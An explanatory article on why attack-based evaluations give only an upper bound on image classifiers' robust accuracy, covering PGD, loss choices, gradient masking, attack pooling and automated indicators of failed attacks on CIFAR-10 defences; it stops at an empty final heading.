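# Do adversarial robustness evaluations overestimate defences? Attack starting points and the bounds on robust accuracy

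## What robust accuracy measures and why an attack can only bound it from above

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score, called a logit, for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. For an image $x$ with $D$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $z = f(x)$ is the vector of $C$ logits and $h(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$ is the prediction. Most classifiers then pass the logits through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities without changing their order, so the prediction stays the same.

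An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network that correctly classified 99.2% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and needs little computation. The attack moved each pixel by up to 0.3 in the direction that most increased the network's error, and accuracy fell to 6.4%.

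A defence is any change to a model or its training that is meant to stop this. The best-known one is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. Earlier researchers had already trained networks on images attacked with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained against a stronger attack that takes several steps, and wrote the whole procedure as a single optimisation problem:

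$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct class, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs that attack finds. Evaluating a defence means solving the inner problem again, as well as possible, on the finished network, and almost all evaluation errors occur in this step.

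### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an attacker with no limits. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

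The running case in what follows is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. The attacker's goal is any wrong answer at all. Their capability is to change every pixel value by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this means at most 8 units up or down, on as many of the values as the attacker likes. The permitted images form a small box around the original, which the literature calls the $\varepsilon$-ball:

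$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^D : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } j\}$$

The 8/255 limit is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted it for CIFAR-10 (and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet) in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, because changes that small should not alter a picture's true class. Real attackers have no reason to stay within such limits, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They defend it because a model that fails within the limits will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, though the reverse doesn't hold.

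Evaluations usually assume the attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, code and gradients (the derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel). Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less.

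### The definition, and why nobody computes it directly

With a threat model in place, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every allowed perturbation. Over $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The $\varepsilon$-ball around an image includes the unaltered image, so any image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

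Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it requires the model to classify every allowed version of an image correctly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 whole-number levels within 8 units of the original, which makes about $10^{3780}$ images to check for a single photograph. Some exact methods avoid checking every image, but they don't scale to large networks, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly, so evaluators search deliberately too.

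### Why a search gives an upper bound

An attack, for this purpose, is any procedure $A$ that takes a test image and returns some image $A(x_i)$ inside its $\varepsilon$-ball. The accuracy under attack is the share of returned images that the model still gets right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h(A(x_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

Suppose the model is truly robust on image $i$. Then it is right everywhere in the ball, and in particular at $A(x_i)$. Every image that counts towards $\mathrm{RA}(f)$ therefore counts towards $\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$ as well, and

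$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \le \mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$$

for any attack whatever, good or bad. The inequality is strict as soon as the attack misses one adversarial example that exists.

Behind the algebra is an asymmetry that Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, puts in terms of what one knows after a run. If the attack fools the model, the model can be fooled on that image, and anyone can confirm it: compare the two images pixel by pixel, check that no value moved by more than $\varepsilon$, and run the classifier once. If the attack doesn't fool the model, nothing follows, because a different attack might have. (The check matters. A bug that lets an attack stray outside the ball produces a figure that may be too low, and then it bounds nothing.)

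The measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially depends on the attack. It was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of a stronger iterative attack, and 45.8% under twenty steps of the same attack. The network and $\varepsilon$ were the same throughout, so the robust accuracy was too, and these runs show only that it was at most 45.8%. Later attacks on the models that Mądry's group released lowered the figure to 44.03% in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), 44.00% in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), and 44.04% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). (Croce and Hein measured a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so this may not be the exact network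 of the 2017 paper.) These three results differ by at most four images on a test set of 10,000, so the true value is plausibly close to 44%, though the strongest attacks in all three studies follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

The overestimate in any evaluation is the gap $\mathrm{Acc}_A(f) - \mathrm{RA}(f)$. It is never negative, but the attack result alone doesn't determine its size. Accuracy under the same attack therefore can't reliably rank two models. If model P scores 50% and model Q scores 46%, their true robust accuracies could be 30% and 45%, because the attack may search well on Q and badly on P. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe accuracy under common attacks as a tractable surrogate for the real objective, and warn that a model may come to satisfy only the surrogate.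 Using gradient-free attacks, they reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

### A trap in the wording

Some papers that propose better attacks call this bound a lower bound. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, define evaluation as looking for a model's "lower bound of robustness". Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack*, complain that existing methods overestimate robustness, "i.e., not approaching the lower bound of robustness". But both groups report lower accuracy under their attacks than under earlier ones, which is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

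The phrase "lower bound" does have a sensible reading, because robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any possible attack could produce, and attacks approach it from above as they improve. But a reader who takes the phrase in its ordinary mathematical sense will think that a result of 44% guarantees correct answers on at least 44% of the images. That guarantee requires a proof, which an attack cannot provide. The share of images that have such a guarantee is called the certified accuracy.

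Reporting error rates instead of accuracy adds to the confusion because it reverses the inequality. Goodfellow writes that attacks give a lower bound on the true error rate, and Gowal and colleagues write that a weak attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Both statements are correct and equivalent to saying that an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

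The iterative attack in the figures above is projected gradient descent, PGD for short, and most white-box attacks in use are variations on it. It starts at some point in the $\varepsilon$-ball and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

At each step the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. (Strictly this is gradient ascent, as Gowal and colleagues concede in a footnote, but the name has stuck.) The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted one. For the box-shaped ball used here, that is plain clipping of each coordinate $u_j$:

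$$\Pi(u)_j = \min\big(\max(u_j,\; x_j - \varepsilon,\; 0),\; x_j + \varepsilon,\; 1\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and a step size of $\alpha = 2$, a colour value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale can range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves the value to 107. The second moves it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and the value stays there until the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues used these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10. Seven steps can move the value by at most 14 units, which is less than the range's width of 16, whereas twenty steps are enough to cross the range and turn back.

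The loss $L$ needs some care. What the evaluator cares about is whether the answer is right or wrong, but that quantity is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes, so its gradient is useless for a search. Attacks climb a smoother stand-in, usually one of these two:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(z,y) = -z_y + \log\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i} \qquad\qquad L_{\mathrm{margin}}(z,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

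The expression on the left is the cross-entropy loss used in training, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The expression on the right is the margin loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. An attack succeeds when the margin loss is positive, but the cross-entropy has no fixed threshold for success. For example, if there are three classes, the first is correct, and an attack moves the logits from $(2.0, 1.0, 0.0)$ to $(1.2, 1.5, 0.0)$, the margin loss goes from $-1.0$ to $+0.3$, so the model now misclassifies the image. The cross-entropy goes from 0.41 to 0.97, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38 for the correct class. We can't tell from the cross-entropy alone whether the model is wrong. Here another class has a probability of 0.51, but if the two wrong classes had shared the remainder equally, at 0.31 each,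 the cross-entropy would have been the same and the model would have been correct. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some.

### Random starts and restarts

The local maximum of the loss that PGD reaches depends on where it starts, so the starting point can determine whether the attack succeeds. The standard starting point is $x^0 = x + \zeta$, where each entry of $\zeta$ is drawn uniformly at random from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ and the sum is clipped to valid pixel values. A restart is another run on the same image with a new $\zeta$, and the attack counts as successful if any run succeeds.

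Gowal and colleagues illustrate the dependence on the starting point with a linear classifier on a single input value, where only one end of the permitted interval gives a wrong answer. PGD moves to that end from any start in one half of the interval. From the other half it moves to the opposite end, where the classifier is still right, and more steps don't help because moving back lowers the loss. One run succeeds with probability 0.5 and two runs with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. In a harsher version, two runs succeed only 25% of the time, so ten runs, or five independent pairs, would all fail with probability $0.75^5 \approx 0.24$. Both versions have an adversarial example that is easy to describe, even when every run misses it.

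On real networks, the choice of random start seems to have little effect on the loss an attack reaches, but trying more starts can still lower the measured robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset. They found that the final losses were tightly clustered and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses. Still, in their MNIST results with 100-step PGD, going from one run to twenty lowered the accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. The two findings are compatible because a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted class of an image near the class boundary, and robust accuracy measures only whether the prediction changes.

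### Taking the worst result per image

Twenty restarts amount to twenty slightly different attacks whose successes the evaluator pools. Goodfellow makes this observation and draws the general lesson, which he calls attack bundling: run all the attacks on every image, count the image as lost if any of them succeeds, and only then take the average. Write $c_a(i) = 1$ if the model is still right on image $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 if not. Then

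$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(i)$$

The pooled figure in the middle is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because choosing the best of several attacks for each image is also an attack. It can't exceed the accuracy under the best single attack on the right, because adding an attack to the pool can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1.

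An invented example with ten images shows how far apart the figures can be. The model misclassifies image 10 even without an attack, attack A succeeds on images 1 to 3, and attack B succeeds on images 3 to 6. Image 7 has an adversarial example that neither attack finds.

| Images | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | A and B pooled | Every allowed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
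| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4–6 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 8–9 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

An evaluator who reports only the stronger attack gets a robust accuracy of 50%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks lowers the figure to 30%, without any further runs. The true value is 20%, because image 7 is also vulnerable, but this can't be seen from the columns for A and B.

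In Goodfellow's extreme case, there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and each attack breaks only one image, different from the others. The best single attack leaves an accuracy of $1 - 1/n$, close to 100% for large $n$, while the robust accuracy is zero. He criticises more strongly papers that list many attacks and present the results for most of them as impressive. In his made-up table, a model has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks, and only the 99% matters.

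In practice the gain from pooling is usually smaller. Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group. Robust accuracy was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the individual attacks and 44.04% when they were pooled, 0.24 percentage points lower than under the best single attack. On another CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under the pool, one of the larger gaps in their results.

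Pooling assumes that the attacker can try every attack and then choose the best result. Goodfellow grants that this assumption may fail when the attacker is short of time or the model is randomised, but an attacker with white-box access can run all the attempts on a private copy of the model and submit only the one that works best.

The gain also depends on the attacks failing on different images. Carlini and colleagues warn against padding an evaluation with near-duplicates, such as PGD and the older basic iterative method, which is almost the same procedure without the random start. If a defence makes gradients useless, which is called gradient masking, many gradient attacks can all fail on the same images where a different kind of search would succeed.

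## Finding out why an attack fails on a defended model

An evaluator can't tell from a failed PGD run alone whether the model is robust on that image or the search missed an adversarial example, so the evaluator has to examine the search. Searches miss adversarial examples for a handful of known reasons, most of which can be detected from the gradients, the loss values, or how accuracy changes with the attack's settings.

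### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help find them. For example, suppose a model rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.04 to 0.07, which changes the rounded value from 0 to 0.1. But the derivative of the rounding step is zero at 0.04 and almost everywhere else, so PGD computes a gradient of zero and stays where it started.

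Training can also cause gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak adversarial training, which uses only single-step attacks, can leave a network whose gradient near each image points in a direction that doesn't help an attacker. The network then withstands FGSM but isn't much harder to fool with other attacks. For the same reason, they think it is dangerous to test a defence only with the attack used to train it.

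Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the way someone designed the defence. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the model has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence adds randomness.
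- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defence that evaluates a network many times in a row.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, by replacing the part that obscured the gradients with a smooth function or by averaging gradients over the defence's randomness.

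Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how an evaluator might have noticed that the attack was failing. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model. An attacker who uses the model's gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack had to be missing adversarial examples. With usable gradients, Athalye and colleagues brought the accuracy down to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

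### Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size

An attack can also fail because it stops too early, even when its gradients are good. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated a defence that combines several deliberately diverse networks. The original evaluation used ten steps of PGD, which left an accuracy of 48%. With 100 steps, the accuracy was 0%.

A badly chosen step size can also make an attack fail. If the steps are too small, the attack never reaches the far side of the ε-ball, and if they are too large, it jumps back and forth over the region that contains adversarial examples. Plotting the loss on a single image at every step usually shows the problem. Under PGD, the loss should rise on most steps, and if it keeps falling back, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step size.

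They also give a rough idea of how many steps are enough. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, although one published case needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there's little reason to use fewer.

### Confident models and the vanishing cross-entropy gradient

More steps can't help when the gradient itself is zero, which happens with the cross-entropy loss if the model is confident enough. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the softmax assigns to class $i$. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels gives

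$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term in the sum pushes the image towards one wrong class and away from the true class, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. If the model gives the wrong classes almost no probability, all the weights are tiny.

Take ten classes, with the true-class logit a distance $g$ above the other nine, which are all equal. Then $p_i = e^{-g}/(1+9e^{-g})$ for every wrong class:

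| Gap $g$ | Weight of each wrong class | Sum of the nine weights | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.057 | No difficulty |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | Weights survive, but the true-class probability rounds to exactly 1 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴³ | Close to the smallest number the format can hold |

A gap of 20 is already enough to remove part of the gradient. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a true-class probability of 1 minus 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. Software that computes the derivative separately for each logit, using $p_y - 1$ for the true class, then gets exactly zero for that class. The attack still pushes the wrong logits up, but it no longer pushes the true one down.

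PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value of 10⁻⁹ moves a pixel as far as a value of 1 would, and small weights alone don't stop the attack. By contrast, an attack that multiplies the step size by the raw gradient would hardly move. PGD stops when the weights round to zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the threshold at a gap of about 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103 for 32-bit and 744 for 64-bit.

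In practice a gap of 100 is often too large as well. The stored weight is only about 27 times the smallest positive 32-bit number, so if the code averages the loss over a batch of 100 images, which divides every gradient by 100, the result rounds to zero. Some hardware also replaces any number below about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, so the gradient disappears once the gap reaches about 87.

Yu and Xu found gaps this large when they measured the difference between the two highest logits on several defended CIFAR-10 models. The gap stayed below 10 for TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, but reached the thousands for a defence called neural level sets. Against neural level sets, 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 79.12%, only slightly below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. The same number of steps with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 40.07%.

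Accuracy under attack that almost equals the clean accuracy is therefore suspicious, and counting the images whose gradient is exactly zero will show whether zero gradients are the cause. The simplest fix is the margin loss, which uses the logits directly, without exponentials. Switching to 64-bit numbers wouldn't have fixed the attack on neural level sets, where most logit gaps are far above 744.

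### Rounding errors and the rescaled loss

Yu and Xu prefer to keep the cross-entropy and rescale the logits first. If $\Delta$ is the current distance between the two highest logits, their loss, which they call MIFPE, is

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}(z, y) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad T \approx 1$$

The attack recomputes $\Delta$ at each step but treats it as a constant when differentiating. In the example above, a gap of 100 becomes a gap of 1, and each wrong class has a weight of 0.085 instead of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

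The rescaled loss, MIFPE, also helped on models whose gaps were never large. On the TRADES model, 100 steps of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 55.21% with the cross-entropy, 53.94% with the margin loss and 53.22% with MIFPE. The best known result was 53.08%, from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps. On a model trained with hypersphere embedding, where the gaps were below 1, robust accuracy was 61.43% with the cross-entropy and 53.85% with MIFPE.

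Yu and Xu attribute these gains to rounding error. They calculated that the relative error in the cross-entropy gradient is smallest when the gap is about 1 and grows again as the gap approaches zero, which would weaken the attack just as it reaches the class boundary. This explanation is hard to accept because the measured accuracy hardly changed when they ran PGD on the TRADES model with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. If rounding were weakening the attack, higher precision should have lowered the measured accuracy.

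Rescaling also changes how the attack weights the wrong classes, which may be the better explanation. Suppose the runner-up is 0.5 below the true class and a third class is 1.0 below. The cross-entropy gives the runner-up 1.6 times the weight of the third class. Rescaling so that the runner-up is 1 below the true class raises that ratio to 2.7, so the attack concentrates more on the class it is closest to reaching. An evaluator can use the loss whichever explanation is right, because a lower accuracy under a valid attack is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

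### Imbalanced gradients and Margin Decomposition

The margin loss has its own weakness. It is the difference of two logits, so its gradient is the sum of a part that raises the highest wrong-class logit $z_{\max}$ and a part that lowers the true-class logit $z_y$. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied the case where the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

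Their toy example has a single input value, which starts at 0 and can be moved anywhere between −2 and +2. Only moving towards −2 changes the prediction. Raising $z_{\max}$ means moving left, but lowering $z_y$ means moving right at first. If, for example, $z_{\max}$ had slope −1 and $-z_y$ had slope +3, their sum would have slope +2, so the attack would move right to the limit of +2 and stay there, with the input still correctly classified. An attack that only raised $z_{\max}$ would have succeeded.

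To measure this on a real network, Ma and colleagues look at the pixels where the two parts disagree in sign. They add up the absolute values of the margin gradient over the pixels where the $z_{\max}$ part is larger (call the total $r_1$) and over those where the $z_y$ part is larger ($r_2$). The gradient imbalance ratio is then

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\; \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

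On an ordinary adversarially trained model the ratio was low, and PGD worked better with the full margin loss than with either part alone. On four models with high ratios, PGD worked better with $z_{\max}$ alone than with the full loss. But the ratio can't be used to rank models by robustness, because one defence was 11 and 34 percentage points more robust than two others even though its ratio was higher.

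The attack they built from this, Margin Decomposition, starts with one part of the loss and then switches to the whole. At step $k$ of restart $r$, it climbs

$$\ell_k^r = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & \text{if } k < K' \text{ and } r \text{ is even} \\ -z_y & \text{if } k < K' \text{ and } r \text{ is odd} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{if } k \geq K' \end{cases}$$

They used 100 steps in total, with $K' = 20$. In each phase the step size begins at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and shrinks gradually to zero. The first phase in effect searches for a good starting point, and the second is close to ordinary PGD from that point.

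Ma and colleagues tested 24 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. On 11 of them, Margin Decomposition lowered the accuracy by more than one percentage point compared with the best other single attack without target classes. Against plain PGD the differences were sometimes enormous:

| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
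| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% |

On the last four models, 100 random restarts of 400 steps each lowered the robust accuracy measured with PGD by less than two points, so restarts were no substitute for Margin Decomposition. But an evaluator who already pools several different attacks has much less to gain from the method. When Ma and colleagues added it to an ensemble of four attacks, the largest improvement over AutoAttack on any CIFAR-10 model was 0.40 points.

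*Imbalanced Gradients: A Subtle Cause of Overestimated Adversarial Robustness* traces much of the imbalance to label smoothing, a training technique that spreads part of the target probability evenly over the wrong classes. This flattens the wrong-class logits and leaves $z_{\max}$ with a weak gradient. Strong label smoothing raised an otherwise undefended network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 7.87%, but Margin Decomposition reduced it to 0.06%. Bilateral training, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation all use label smoothing, so an evaluator who sees it in a training recipe has reason to try attacking the logits separately.

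### Checks to run, in order

A few checks that require no knowledge of the defence reveal most of these faults. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. recommend largely the same checks, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least compute.

The first test is to increase ε and check that accuracy falls to zero. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every image grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and most CIFAR-10 images are already unrecognisable at about 0.2. If accuracy levels off above zero, the problem is in the attack, however good the defence is. Accuracy should also never rise as ε increases, because a larger ball contains every image in a smaller one.

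The evaluator then varies the number of steps at the ε of interest. An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack, and if it doesn't, it is probably getting stuck. Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference to accuracy. If accuracy drops noticeably, the evaluator keeps doubling the number of steps until accuracy settles.

Black-box attacks come last because they can need more than 100,000 queries per image. They include attacks that use only the model's outputs, transfer of adversarial examples from a similar model, and random sampling inside the ball. For random sampling, Carlini and colleagues suggest about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. None of these attacks should beat the white-box attack. The comparison should be made image by image, because an average can hide images that only the black-box attack breaks, and those images can help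 locate the fault in the white-box attack. The comparison may miss a fault when the defence is randomised, because randomised defences tend to defeat gradient-free attacks as well.

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and imbalanced gradients bear them out. Ma and colleagues ran the checks on the four badly overrated models. The figures are the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded, and the last column follows from the accuracies given above:

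| Defence | One step (FGSM) | PGD | PGD without a limit | Transfer | Gradient-free (SPSA) | Random | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.1 | 27.5 | 100 | 10.9 | 24.8 | 0 | 54.9 |
| Feature scattering | 22.6 | 31.4 | 100 | 11.1 | 28.2 | 0 | 57.8 |
| Bilateral | 28.9 | 39.1 | 100 | 9.2 | 36.0 | 0 | 60.6 |
| Sensible | 27.3 | 40.1 | 100 | 9.9 | 37.9 | 0 | 60.1 |

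All four models pass. PGD beats the single step, reaches 100% without a limit, and beats every black-box attack, yet it misses at least 20% of the images that Margin Decomposition breaks. (The random search covered only images on which PGD had failed.)

The loss function explains the gradient-free result. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes to the image, so if the loss slopes the wrong way, SPSA goes the wrong way too. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-phase loss, its success rate rose to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, 45.6% on feature scattering and 48.8% on sensible training. All three rates are higher than PGD's, so the black-box check would have exposed the problem if it had used a different loss from the white-box attack.

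### Six indicators of a failed attack

Published checklists have not prevented bad evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen defences, which its authors developed by reading each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable and then studying its source code. Pintor and colleagues note that all thirteen appeared after the checklist of Carlini and colleagues and had still overestimated their robustness. They concluded that the advice was too hard to apply by hand, and turned it into six tests that a program can run on the attack itself:

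| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component with an approximation |
| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the loss over the model's randomness or over nearby points |
| 3. Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point of the whole run |
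| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still improved the loss noticeably | More steps or a larger step size |
| 5. Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator puts a number on convergence. Let $\hat L^{(t)}$ be the best loss the attack has reached by step $t$ of $n$. The indicator triggers if

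$$D = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_t \hat L^{(t)} - \min_t \hat L^{(t)}} \geq 0.01$$

Suppose the margin loss rises from −3.0 to −0.5 over 100 steps and is −0.6 after step 90. The last 10 steps account for 0.1 of the total rise of 2.5, so $D = 0.1/2.5 = 0.04$. The attack has failed because the margin loss is still negative, but the loss was still rising when the attack stopped.

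Silent success is a programming error in which an attack finds a valid adversarial example but discards it. Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe it, and they found it in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial attacks (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). In the original attack on one defence with a very irregular loss, this happened on 23% of the images.

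The order of the repairs matters because some faults make the later tests meaningless. The evaluator first checks indicators 1 and 2 on a few images and repairs the gradients if either triggers. The evaluator then attacks all the images, checks indicators 3 to 5, and reruns the attack wherever they trigger. Indicator 6 is for attacks that still fail when nothing else is wrong.

Pintor and colleagues tried the procedure on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Most of these defences had evaluations already known to be wrong. They also ran APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, two automatic versions of PGD from AutoAttack. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy, and APGD-DLR uses a margin loss divided by the spread of the logits.

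| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated softmax | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy loss, discarded successes | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Random changes to the image | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
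| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps shrink with the gradient | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, stuck in the rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither automatic attack was reliable alone, since each left accuracy above 50% on at least two defences that the repaired attacks broke almost completely. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and an ordinary adversarially trained one. No indicator triggered, and the accuracies were 0% and 48% respectively.

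The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. It triggered on all six further models that Pintor and colleagues took from recent publications, and they called the robustness claims for these models unreliable. For one of the six, which its developers had trained with extra unlabelled images, Ma and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 59.56% with AutoAttack and 59.53% with their own ensemble, compared with 61.99% with plain PGD. The indicator had triggered on four of the ten images tested, which would suggest a much larger error than later attacks have found. The same test also missed the imbalanced gradients in the table above, where PGD without a limit succeeded every time. A trigger is therefore a reason to try another loss, but it is weak evidence of how far off the accuracy is. Pintor and colleagues also stress that the absence of a trigger does not prove an evaluation sound, since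 the indicators detect only known faults.

### The path of the attack and the robustness of the model

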